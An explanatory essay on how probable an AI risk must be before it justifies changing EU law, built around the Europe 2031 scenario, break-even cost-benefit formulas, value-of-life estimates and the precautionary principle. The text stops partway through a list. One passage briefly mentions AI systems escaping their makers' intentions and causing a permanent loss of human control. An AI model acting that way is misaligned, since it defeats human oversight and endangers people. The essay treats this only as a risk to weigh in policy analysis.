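# How probable an AI risk must be before it justifies reshaping national and EU law

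## What is the dispute over probability and AI legislation?

A probability threshold is how likely people think a risk must be before it justifies a given measure. Thresholds matter in AI policy because the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, and because the proposed responses differ enormously in cost. A government can pay a few research teams to study a danger, or it can rewrite its permitting rules, labour code and budget around AI. Some people think a small chance of disaster justifies the research, but reject the broader changes until someone shows them that disaster is likely. That position came up in the summer of 2026 in an argument over a piece of fiction.

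### The scenario

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) follows two invented characters, a European Commission official and a German founder in Silicon Valley, from January 2025 to March 2031. Its seven authors are researchers, think-tank staff and investors. According to its *About* page (2026), Daan Juijn directs research at the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank, and others have co-written the Dutch national AI plan and the International AI Safety Report.

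The early chapters retell real events, and the fiction begins in August 2026. In 2027 a freely downloadable model with strong hacking skills sets off a wave of ransomware attacks, and the United States and China ban open versions of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A year later the United States forces the Netherlands to cut exports to China by ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips. In 2029 the United States rations frontier AI by country and halves the computing power its cloud companies allot to most of Europe. Foreign firms then buy up distressed European carmakers while French debt grows out of control. The story ends with an American ultimatum for control of ASML, which leaves Europe to choose between becoming a US protectorate, turning to China and declining alone.

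The summary of Europe 2031 makes five recommendations. Europe should invest massively in data centres, chips and energy, with special economic zones, fast permits and American partners. It should form a coalition with other middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. It should reform labour markets on the Danish "flexicurity" model, which makes dismissal easier and pays for income support and retraining. It should build on its strengths in robotics and industrial AI, and it should offer voters a positive picture of what AI can do for them.

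The argument about probability is so sharp because the building programme is so large. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity rises from about 5% to 15% by 2031, when the world total would be around 370 gigawatts. Frederike Kaltheuner calculates in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* that this share would be 55 gigawatts, compared with roughly 2 today, and would use more electricity each year than Germany did in 2024. Europe would reach almost 21 gigawatts by 2031 under current policy, according to the forecast, so the recommendation accounts for about 34 of the 55 gigawatts.

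The authors do not want Europe to rely on moonshots, which are large research or industrial bets with a low chance of success and a very large payoff. In the summary, they criticise policy that settles for inferior European products while hoping that "worthwhile but unlikely moonshots" pay off. Juijn was gentler in an interview for Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Juijn said the EU should keep funding ambitious projects, including the "world models" of the physical environment that the French researcher Yann LeCun champions, but should assume that by default it has lost the contest over frontier language models.

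The authors attach no probability to their story. They call it plausible enough to take very seriously, but say that it is not a prediction and that the exact dates and events are not the point. They come closest to reasoning about odds in the epilogue, where the Commission official imagines an oracle at the door. The oracle tells a person who barely exercises to qualify for the Olympic 200-metre freestyle within three years, or the world will end. The person should obviously train, even though qualifying is close to hopeless. This reasoning is sound when the danger is certain and the remedy is doubtful. But the example assumes that the oracle is right, and legislators have no such certainty about the danger.

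### Alarm or analysis

Several critics challenged the assumptions that the story form leaves unstated. In *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, Sarah Weiler identifies four assumptions behind the recommendations. The first is that data centres on European soil would protect the EU from American coercion, although the leading AI companies would still be American. The second is that building the centres would not speed up AI, or that the speed-up is tolerable. The third is that material assets are the only dependable source of power. The fourth is that the conflict is between countries, when it may be between a few dominant companies and everybody else.

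A commenter replied that a story exists to change minds and should not be judged as an analysis, just as a fire alarm is not judged as a fire-safety report. The commenter also asked whether the scenario had stifled debate or started it. Weiler largely agreed about stories and admitted that she knew little about what people in Brussels were discussing. But she argued that a story needs analysis alongside it, because acting in an ill-considered direction is worse than not acting.

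The comparison to a fire alarm is weaker than it seems. People tolerate false fire alarms because leaving a building takes ten minutes. A warning has to be right far more often to justify tens of gigawatts of data centres and a new labour code.

Kaltheuner writes that a government can dismiss a danger that is real or commit itself to one that is not, and that the Europe 2031 scenario dramatises only the first error. It is also easy to raise alarm about the second. Max von Thun opens *What Europe 2031 gets wrong* with a rival story in which Europe borrows hundreds of billions of euros to subsidise American data centres, the AI bubble bursts, and many of the centres sit idle.

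Events gave the scenario some support. A US order suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model on 12 June 2026, the day after the scenario came out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*. In the scenario, Washington does not block frontier models from Europe until 2029, as Schaefer (2026) points out in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. HTEC's *Europe is arguing about AI sovereignty and missing the actual problem* reports that access came back after roughly three weeks. So access can be cut off overnight, but three weeks is too short to show what a lasting cut-off would do to an economy.

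### The four-part argument

The clearest statement of the threshold dispute comes from a commenter under Weiler's essay who signs as pmanen. Earlier in the thread pmanen had attacked the remedy, finding it incoherent to dread American control and then invite more American infrastructure. The later comment turns to probability. It grants that a non-zero chance of highly dangerous superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, justifies investment in moonshot safety research. The scenario, pmanen argues, needs a narrower case, in which all of the following hold:

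- AI becomes so advanced that it devastates economies without the best model. Today's inequalities are manageable by comparison, such as Denmark's exclusive right to produce the drug Ozempic.
- No rival company or country has a model close enough to soften the blow.
- AI stops short of superintelligence, which in pmanen's view would bring such abundance that economic competition would no longer matter.
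- All this is probable enough to require a drastic reshaping of the priorities of Europe's legislation and economy.

The conditions about devastation, rivals and superintelligence are factual claims that will each turn out true or false. A forecaster can at least try to estimate their probability, though how good such estimates are is a large separate question. How much probability is "enough" is a judgement about thresholds. Nobody can settle it by watching AI progress, because the answer depends on how bad the harm would be, what drawbacks reshaping the law would have, and who bears the consequences if the forecast is wrong. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about the threshold. pmanen gives neither a probability nor a threshold.

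Some invented numbers show how the factual part works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI reaches the point of devastating economies without the best model. If it does, suppose a 40% chance that no rival is close. If both are true, suppose a 70% chance that AI stops short of superintelligence. The chance of all three together is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14%.

Each condition looks fairly likely, or at least unsurprising, but the probability that all three hold is about one in seven. Small disagreements about each condition also compound. A pessimist who puts the three probabilities at 70%, 60% and 80% gets a combined probability of 34%, while a sceptic who puts them at 30%, 20% and 50% gets 3%.

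The 40% and the 70% have to be conditional probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold, because the conditions affect one another's likelihood. Kaltheuner argues that the scenario needs AI that speeds up its own improvement, since otherwise rivals catch up with the leader. But runaway improvement would also make superintelligence more likely. The scenario therefore requires progress within a rather narrow range, fast enough that no rival can catch up but slow enough to stop short of superintelligence.

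The superintelligence condition may not be needed. It rests on pmanen's guess that superintelligence would make everyone rich, but if a foreign government controlled it and chose not to share, Europe might be more dependent than ever. Without that condition, the illustrative total rises from 14% to 20%. However, the list also omits a step the scenario requires, that somebody withholds the best model from Europe. If that step has a 60% chance and the other three figures stay the same, the total falls from 14% to 8.4%.

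There is a more general reason not to stop at 14%. It is the chance of one path to the harm, and a government cares about the harm by whatever path it arrives. Von Thun's rival story contains another path: after a clash over Greenland, Washington shuts off cloud computing and chips, and Europe's economy collapses without any decisive gap between AI models. A slower one appears in Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, who describe European start-ups that rent American models, lose control over their costs and then find their suppliers competing with them. If such routes had a 10% chance of causing equal damage in the worlds where pmanen's path fails, the total would be

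0.14 + (0.86 × 0.10) = 0.226, or about 23%.

A long chain of premises makes a particular story improbable, but it does not show that the danger behind the story is improbable. The paper disclaims its specific dates and events, so it is fair to read it as a warning about that broader danger. That reading requires an estimate of how probable the wider class of futures is, which the paper does not give.

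Such an estimate would be hard to defend. Experts face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on probabilities or on the model that would produce them, and AI's economic future seems to fit that description. One side expects AI to match the industrial revolution within years. Kaltheuner counters with the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, that even transformative technologies spread slowly and with friction. The two sides disagree about how economies absorb inventions, and averaging their percentages would not resolve that. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, calls AI's trajectory "radically uncertain" in *AI Preparedness*. It sketches five futures, from a plateau to a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement, and looks for policies that do not depend on any one of them occurring.

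### What the probability has to justify

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. It explains why pmanen can accept moonshot research so easily. A €1 billion programme with a 2% chance of averting €100 billion of damage has an expected benefit of €2 billion, twice its cost, even though it has a 98% chance of achieving nothing. The 2% already combines the chance that the danger is real, say 10%, with the chance that the research works against it, say 20%. "Non-zero" is too generous a test even for research, because this programme's expected benefit would be less than its cost if its chance of success were below 1%.

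The same calculation applies to a statute, though the costs are different. Whether law should also face a stricter test than spending is a separate question. Either way, "reshaping the law" is too vague for a single threshold, because the measures under discussion range from trivial to enormous. The table lists them roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Measure | What it does | What society loses if the danger never comes |
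|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Pays people to study or reduce the danger | The money |
| Reporting duty | Makes developers disclose incidents, plans or test results | Staff time and some commercial secrecy |
| Mandatory testing | Makes developers check models for particular dangers | Testing costs and some delay |
| Licensing | Forbids an activity without prior permission | Longer delay, and good products that the authority refuses |
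| Ban | Forbids a system or practice outright | Every benefit of the forbidden thing |
| Reordering of public spending | Turns budgets, energy and industrial policy towards AI | Whatever else the money and power would have supplied |

This order is approximate, since a ban on one narrow practice may be less of a burden than a licence that every developer needs. Juijn and colleagues are asking for the heaviest item. They are also asking for legal changes that mostly do not restrict AI: quicker permits for data centres and easier dismissal of workers. A reader who takes "AI legislation" to mean safety rules will misjudge what the 14% has to justify.

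### Catastrophe and dependence

Laws to prevent an AI catastrophe address a different harm from laws to keep Europe from depending on foreign AI. A catastrophe here means mass death or a permanent loss of human control, caused by misuse of AI or by systems that don't act as their makers intended. Dependence means that Europeans survive but work, trade and defend themselves on terms set by foreign companies and governments. The scenario Europe 2031 treats both dangers as real. Its FAQ describes a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, with human extinction among the worst cases, and explains that the scenario deliberately sets this risk aside because Europe needs agency before it can reduce any risk.

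Evidence for one danger is weak evidence for the other, and can even be evidence against it. If pmanen is right about abundance, a higher chance of superintelligence strengthens the case for laws against catastrophe and weakens the case for a race to secure access. The remedies can also conflict. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Schaefer that Europe should not copy the American model of giant cloud companies and huge autonomous systems, because of the consequences for safety. Weiler worries that a European build-out would accelerate frontier development. The Europe 2031 forecast argues that chip factories already run close to full capacity, so hosting more chips in Europe would mostly move them from somewhere else. That answers the worry about total computing power, but not the worry that governments will relax their rules to compete for data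 centres.

Juijn connects the two cases. Juijn told Science|Business that the EU's AI Act works only if American providers fear losing the European market, and that they will have little reason to keep serving it when computing power is scarce. On this view, Europe needs data centres to enforce its safety law. The argument is coherent, but it requires two further premises. The data centres must give Europe real leverage over companies that own much of the equipment inside them, and European governments must then choose to use that leverage for safety.

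## Does cost-benefit reasoning set a minimum probability?

Cost-benefit analysis gives a minimum probability, but it differs for each measure. The commenter pmanen asked whether AI-driven devastation is probable enough to justify reshaping Europe's laws. Before answering, an economist would also want to know what the reshaping would cost, how large the loss would be, and how much of the danger the reshaping would remove.

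### The break-even formula

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. If a government does nothing, the expected loss is p × L. Now suppose a measure costs C, whether or not the disaster comes, and removes a share r of the risk. The expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but the government has also paid C. The measure is worth having when

p × r × L > C.

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, at which the measure's expected benefit equals its cost:

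p* = C / (r × L).

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied this formula to American counterterrorism spending. By 2009 that spending was $75 billion a year higher than before the attacks of September 2001, and they assumed, generously, that the extra money removed 45% of the risk. If each attack did $100 million of damage, the extra spending would break even only if terrorists would otherwise carry out 1,667 attacks a year. It would also break even if a nuclear explosion in Manhattan, costing $5 trillion, would otherwise happen once every thirty years. But Mueller and Stewart add that anyone who thinks such an explosion is that likely should spend the money on stopping nuclear terrorism, not on general security.

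In a European example, the loss is €1,800 billion, about a tenth of the EU's annual output, and three measures cost €0.2 billion, €20 billion and €180 billion. If each removes a quarter of the risk, the cheapest measure breaks even at a probability of 0.2 / (0.25 × 1,800), or about 0.04%. The table also covers measures that remove a smaller or larger share of the risk.

| Measure | Cost | Break-even if it removes 5% of the risk | If it removes 25% | If it removes 50% |
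|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest law | €0.2 billion | 0.22% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Large programme | €20 billion | 22% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Reordering of the economy | €180 billion | Never | 40% | 20% |

"Never" means that the formula gives 200%. The reordering would lose money even if the disaster were certain.

A law and a research programme that each cost €20 billion and remove the same share of the risk are justified at the same minimum probability of disaster. The minimum for a €20 billion research programme that removes 5% of the risk is 500 times as high as for a €0.2 billion law that removes 25% of it. So pmanen's ranking, in which research needs only a small chance of disaster and legal change needs a large one, holds when the legal change is expensive but not when it is a cheap reporting duty.

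In the previous section's invented example, the chance that all of pmanen's factual conditions hold was 14%. At that probability, if each measure removes 25% of the risk, the law and the programme pass the cost-benefit test but the reordering fails. The reordering would have to remove about 71% of the risk to break even.

Some adjustments can change these thresholds substantially. The analyst subtracts from C any benefits a measure brings even if the disaster never happens. Faster permits that also speed up wind farms, for example, might have no net cost, and would then be justified even without a risk of disaster. The formula also leaves out what a government gains by waiting for better evidence.

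The effectiveness r is usually the least well-supported number. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check from a survey of 272 experts, who answered anonymously several times and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions, and 12% if governments and organisations take "pragmatic" ones. That implies an r of about 44%. But the researchers deliberately left the precautions unspecified, so each expert may have imagined a different package. The figure also covers efforts by governments and organisations in general, and a single EU law would be only part of those.

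### Putting a value on deaths

When the harm is dependence on foreign AI, the loss (L) is mostly income, which economists can at least try to count. The loss from a catastrophe is harder to count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also multiplies probability by loss, but adds that the equation does not supply an agreed value for humanity's future.

Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on preventing ordinary deaths. Researchers estimate how much people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, often 1 in 10,000 over a year. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 for that cut, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. In *How Much Should Governments Pay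 to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley explain that some researchers ask people directly, while others look at spending on smoke alarms and bike helmets or at the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay.

The $11.8 million figure applies to small risks spread over many people, and is not the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death. It becomes less reliable as the risk grows, because people cannot pay more than they have.

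Even a low value per life changes the thresholds a great deal. If each European life is worth €3 million, an invented figure well below the American one, an AI disaster that killed 1% of the EU's 450 million people would cost €13.5 trillion. The €180 billion reordering would then break even at a probability of about 5% instead of 40%. If the disaster killed everyone in the EU, the threshold would be about 0.05%. The probability needed to justify a law against catastrophe can therefore be hundreds of times lower than the probability needed to justify a law against dependence, even when the measures cost the same and work equally well. In practice the measures would differ, and a data centre built to reduce dependence may do nothing to prevent extinction.

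Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life to test a $400 billion, ten-year American package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the package reduces the probability of one by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 55%. With 330 million Americans, the package saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because people value later benefits less, they discount that sum at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion, still more than the package costs.

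They chose most of these assumptions to make the package look worse. They use the lowest official value of life, charge all the costs at the start and count no foreign lives. If they instead assume a 0.5-point reduction, which they think is more accurate, and use the standard value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

The 0.1-point reduction in risk is harder to accept. Shulman and Thornley suggest that, across a huge set of worlds like this one, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. On their cautious assumptions the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the margin for error is not large. In their itemised budget of about $320 billion, AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion and pandemic defences get nearly all the rest. The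 calculation is good support for AI safety research, but has little bearing on an economy rebuilt around AI.

Shulman and Thornley also want to keep longtermist arguments out of government policy. Longtermists care especially about humanity's distant future, and many of them think the loss would be overwhelming if future generations never existed. If a government adopted that premise, L would become so large that the government would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, or hold back useful technologies that carry very small dangers. Voters would reject such policies, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. They also think longtermists would lose little by doing so, because the best protections already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test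 and the returns on further spending diminish quickly. Longtermists can still persuade people to care more about the future. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each a year for refuges that help survivors rebuild, the government could justifiably spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone and arrives at much larger sums. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States lost about 4% of its output while dealing with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones admits that the analogy is limited, because the pandemic was short and few people believe that 4% was the ideal amount. Much of the loss also came from individuals who cut back their own activity, so it is weak evidence of what a government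 would choose to spend.

A better argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over the ten or twenty years in which the danger might arrive, that would justify spending 5 to 10% of income a year, if the spending worked.

To include that condition, Jones models a person who divides income between consumption now and protection, which raises the chance of being alive later. The best division is the one where the last dollar does equally well in both uses. If s is the share of income that goes to protection, this means

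s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low guess and combines it with a 1% risk and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three figures implies that society should spend 1.8% of its income on protection.

Jones then builds a fuller version. In its baseline, half of the 1% risk cannot be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest, lowering the total risk only from 1% to 0.75%. Optimal spending is still 15.8% of GDP each year for a decade, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%.

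Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran ten million simulations with random values for the risk (between 0 and 2%), the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%. When Jones raises the maximum risk to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero optimal spending falls to about 13%.

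In the model, optimal spending is zero when the risk is very low or when money does little to reduce it, so the model implies a minimum probability. With the baseline inputs, Jones's approximation implies that society should spend nothing if the risk is below about 0.33%. If spending is one-fifth as effective, the cutoff rises to about 1.7%. An expert who puts the risk at 1% would therefore support either a large programme or none, depending only on how effective the spending is.

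Jones has no data on how much risk such spending would remove. The simulations assume that spending a year's GDP would remove between none and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. In slides for an August 2025 talk with the same title, Jones lists possible strategies, such as slowing down and concentrating on narrow medical AI, as open questions. Jones also recommends spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year in the United States, and calls this "straightforward" to justify. That amount is far below the model's averages, and is a more sensible basis for policy while so little is known about what works.

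### What risk is worth taking for growth

The main drawback of some laws is that society loses the benefits of the technology they prevent. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies an extreme case in which AI would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10% but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. Jones calculates the largest chance worth taking. This is also the break-even probability for a ban that would remove the whole danger, so society should give up the growth if the risk is higher.

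The highest acceptable risk depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should accept up to a 35% chance of extinction in exchange for the faster growth. The acceptable risk falls to 4.9% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, and to 1.9% with a coefficient of 3. Economists commonly use coefficients in this range.

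The drop is so steep because a coefficient of 2 puts a ceiling on well-being. In Jones's model, if today's average American has a well-being of 6, infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, a small gain compared with what extinction would take away. Even an AI that delivered infinite consumption at once would justify a risk of only about 7%, partly because ordinary growth would eventually provide some of that gain anyway.

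If AI also halved the death rate and so doubled life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable risk would be 29% with a coefficient of 2 and 26.5% with a coefficient of 3. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and they offset the years that extinction would take away. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same odds in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than these figures suggest.

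So two people who agree on every forecast about AI could put the threshold for a ban at 2% and 35%.

### Measures that pass alone but not together

Break-even calculations usually treat one danger at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015) prove in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can go wrong, because averting every catastrophe may be a mistake even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost.

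In their small example, society faces two catastrophes. Each will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents it, and each would halve consumption at that date. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. If the other catastrophe is still going to happen, people would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent one, so each measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%.

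Society should prevent exactly one of the two catastrophes, because the first sacrifice makes people poorer and so the second hurts more. On the paper's scale of welfare, where less negative is better, doing nothing scores −5, preventing one catastrophe −4.62 and preventing both −4.73. A minimum probability would not help here, because both catastrophes are certain.

A government cannot always start with the worst danger and work down the list. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which preventing the first is the most attractive single project, but the best overall plan is to prevent the other two and not the first.

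These problems arise only when the measures are numerous or large compared with the economy. A €0.2 billion reporting law has no noticeable effect on what else Europe can afford. The €180 billion reordering is about 1% of EU output, and the case for it would weaken if Europe were also paying for rearmament, climate policy and pandemic defences. The effect matters most for Jones's averages, because a society that spent 8% of GDP on AI risk would run out of money if it applied the same reasoning to every other threat.

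The value of preventing one danger can also depend on what other dangers exist. In Martin and Pindyck's model, other dangers usually raise it, because people who expect to be poorer place a higher value on the consumption they can save. By contrast, *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a threat of human extinction makes people more impatient, since there may be no future to enjoy, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. This may help explain why governments underinvest in prevention, but it is a poor reason for them to keep doing so.

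### When tiny probabilities decide

All these thresholds fall as the loss L grows. If L is large enough, the formula justifies any cost at any probability above zero, which many people see as a sign that the reasoning has failed.

The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. The passer-by thinks the chance of this is one in a trillion, so the mugger raises the offer until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Philosophers call the view that allows this fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines a fanatic as someone who holds that for any bad outcome, however terrible, there is some tiny chance of an even greater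 disaster that is worse.

Fanaticism is hard to reject without creating other problems. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The Devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. The next ticket gives a hundred years and is again slightly less reliable, and so on. Each exchange seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for an unimaginably long life with less than one chance in a billion trillion of working.

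Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices has an unpleasant feature. Either it is reckless, and the person should keep trading, or it is timid, and the person may refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

Russell also examines Hayden Wilkinson's "Indology" argument for fanaticism. Wilkinson argues that if people reject fanaticism but keep some modest principles about risk, their choices can depend on how well life went in ancient India, which they cannot affect. They may even know that they would choose one option whatever they learned about ancient India, yet have to choose the other until they learn it.

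The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* that people can set the theory aside when the values become huge, just as they did without it for most of history. That is good advice for a legislature facing a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome is used to justify a demand, but it is less useful for AI because people disagree about whether the case is that extreme.

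Economists met a similar problem in climate policy. In 2009 Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem: under certain assumptions, the expected loss from catastrophe is infinite, so society should pay almost anything to reduce it. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Say there is a 1/2 chance that consumption falls to half its present level, a 1/4 chance that it falls to a quarter, a 1/8 chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on without end. If misery doubles whenever consumption halves, each possibility adds the same amount to the expected loss:

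1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum never stops growing. The worst outcomes become less likely, but they become worse just as quickly.

William Nordhaus, the climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall slowly and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the total can be finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. In the example, a floor under consumption would be enough, because the list of outcomes would then end. Nordhaus also pointed out that people do not behave as if extinction were infinitely bad, since they do not spend unlimited amounts to prevent tiny risks such as asteroid strikes. The value of a statistical life limits the harm in the same way. In Jones's spending model, each person who dies in an AI catastrophe suffers a finite loss, equivalent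 to about 180 years of consumption.

Another response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this approach and suggests a personal cutoff of about one in two quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying within the day. The gap between these numbers is a problem, since there seems to be no argument for choosing one cutoff over another.

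Cutoffs also depend on how someone describes the danger. A thousand separate threats, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, add up to about a 1% chance that at least one occurs. A government that ignored each threat would ignore that 1% as well. Anyone could get a serious risk below the cutoff by dividing it into enough detailed scenarios. A risk that an individual can reasonably ignore may also matter a lot to a state. If each of the EU's 450 million people faces an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of death, about 4,500 will die.

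### Choosing the least bad worst case

Calculating expected value requires a probability, and under deep uncertainty nobody has one that others accept. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues that a government may then sometimes use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He does not recommend the rule for general use, since following it everywhere, even when the odds are known, would rule out ordinary activities such as crossing a road. The case for it is good when officials cannot assign probabilities, one option could end in catastrophe, and avoiding that option does not cost too much or create grave dangers of its own.

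Sunstein has also warned about the opposite mistake, which he calls probability neglect. When emotions are strong, people focus on the terrible outcome and forget how unlikely it is. Mueller and Stewart use this idea to explain American counterterrorism. They quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who observes that worst-case thinking can support either side of an argument. For example, a nuclear plant might melt down, but without it the country might run out of power and descend into anarchy.

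Europe's AI debate has the same structure. If Europe does not build data centres, the worst case is that it becomes an American protectorate, as in the Europe 2031 scenario. If it builds them, the worst case is that it helps to speed up a technology that nobody can control. Maximin favours not building if extinction is counted among the possible outcomes, and building if only economic outcomes are counted.

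Maximin also favours some protections over others that the break-even formula treats as equal. If the €20 billion programme makes the €1,800 billion disaster 25% less likely, the disaster can still happen, and the worst case rises to €1,820 billion. A government following maximin would therefore do nothing. If the programme instead makes the disaster 25% less damaging, the worst case falls to €1,370 billion, and the government would adopt it even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. The two programmes have the same expected value. Maximin therefore favours backup systems and emergency plans over rules that make accidents rarer.

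### Are the probabilities for AI tiny?

Most published estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are too high to fit the comparison with Pascal's mugging that opponents of AI legislation sometimes make. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Saeri and colleagues report much lower estimates from forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of 800 million deaths by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. How much to trust these estimates is a separate question, but people buy insurance against events less likely than the lowest of them, which equals Buffon's cutoff and is hundreds of billions of times higher than Monton's.

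The probability that a particular measure averts the disaster, p × r, is often far smaller than p, the probability of the disaster. If the chance of disaster is 5% and a law removes a thousandth of the risk, the law has a 1-in-20,000 chance of averting the disaster. Somebody can, without contradiction, find the danger alarming and think this law is very unlikely to prevent it.

To break even, a measure must have at least a C / L probability of averting the disaster, where C is its cost and L is the loss. If the loss is €1,800 billion, that minimum is about 1 in 9,000 for the €0.2 billion law, 1.1% for the €20 billion programme and 10% for the €180 billion reordering. None of these probabilities is small enough to be Pascalian, and 10% is a high requirement for any single policy to meet.

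The calculation becomes Pascalian only when L is vast. If the loss is the death of everyone in the EU, valued at €3 million each, the small law is justified by a 1-in-6.75-million chance of preventing it. If L also includes trillions of possible future people, the required chance is too small for anyone to estimate, and a lobbyist could use the same reasoning to defend almost any law. A government that counts only people who are alive, or soon will be, avoids this problem in most of its decisions. This is a practical reason to follow Shulman and Thornley's advice, in addition to their democratic one.

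It can be reasonable to act on odds of one in several million. Road-safety rules reduce the risk of a single journey by similar amounts, and they are not considered fanatical. But people in a country make billions of journeys, so a good road-safety rule will almost certainly save somebody, while a law to prevent extinction with the same expected benefit will almost certainly save nobody. Cost-benefit analysis values the two equally. A voter who doesn't could reasonably ask for better evidence that the extinction law would work, and a higher estimate of the danger would not provide it.

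## What evidence of risk do courts require before a government may regulate?

When a company sues to overturn a law, European and American judges rarely name a probability that the risk must reach. They mostly ask whether the government has evidence of a real risk, and leave politicians to decide how much risk is too much. These standards were developed for antibiotics, pesticides and industrial chemicals, but they also bear on pmanen's condition that AI-driven devastation be "probable enough".

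### The precautionary principle

EU authorities usually rely on the precautionary principle to act against a serious potential harm before science has established the risk. The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment and do not define it. Officials therefore use the guidelines in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000).

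Under the guidelines, officials can invoke the principle once potentially dangerous effects have been identified and the most complete scientific evaluation possible still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. They should not use the lack of a proven cause or a probability figure as a reason to do nothing. They should also consider the views of scientists in the minority, provided those scientists are credible and reputable.

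The principle therefore applies exactly when nobody can fill in the break-even formula, but it does not require officials to act. The Commission calls choosing an acceptable level of risk an "eminently political" responsibility and accepts that doing nothing may be right. Toxicologists, for example, can estimate how many people a pesticide might harm, but their training gives them no special authority on whether cheaper food is worth that harm.

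If officials do act, they can fund research, warn the public, issue a recommendation or pass a binding law. The Commission does not set a lower probability for research than for legislation. It sets six conditions on measures of every kind:

- Measures should be proportional to the chosen level of protection and should not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider less restrictive alternatives, although a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.
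- They should not discriminate between comparable situations.
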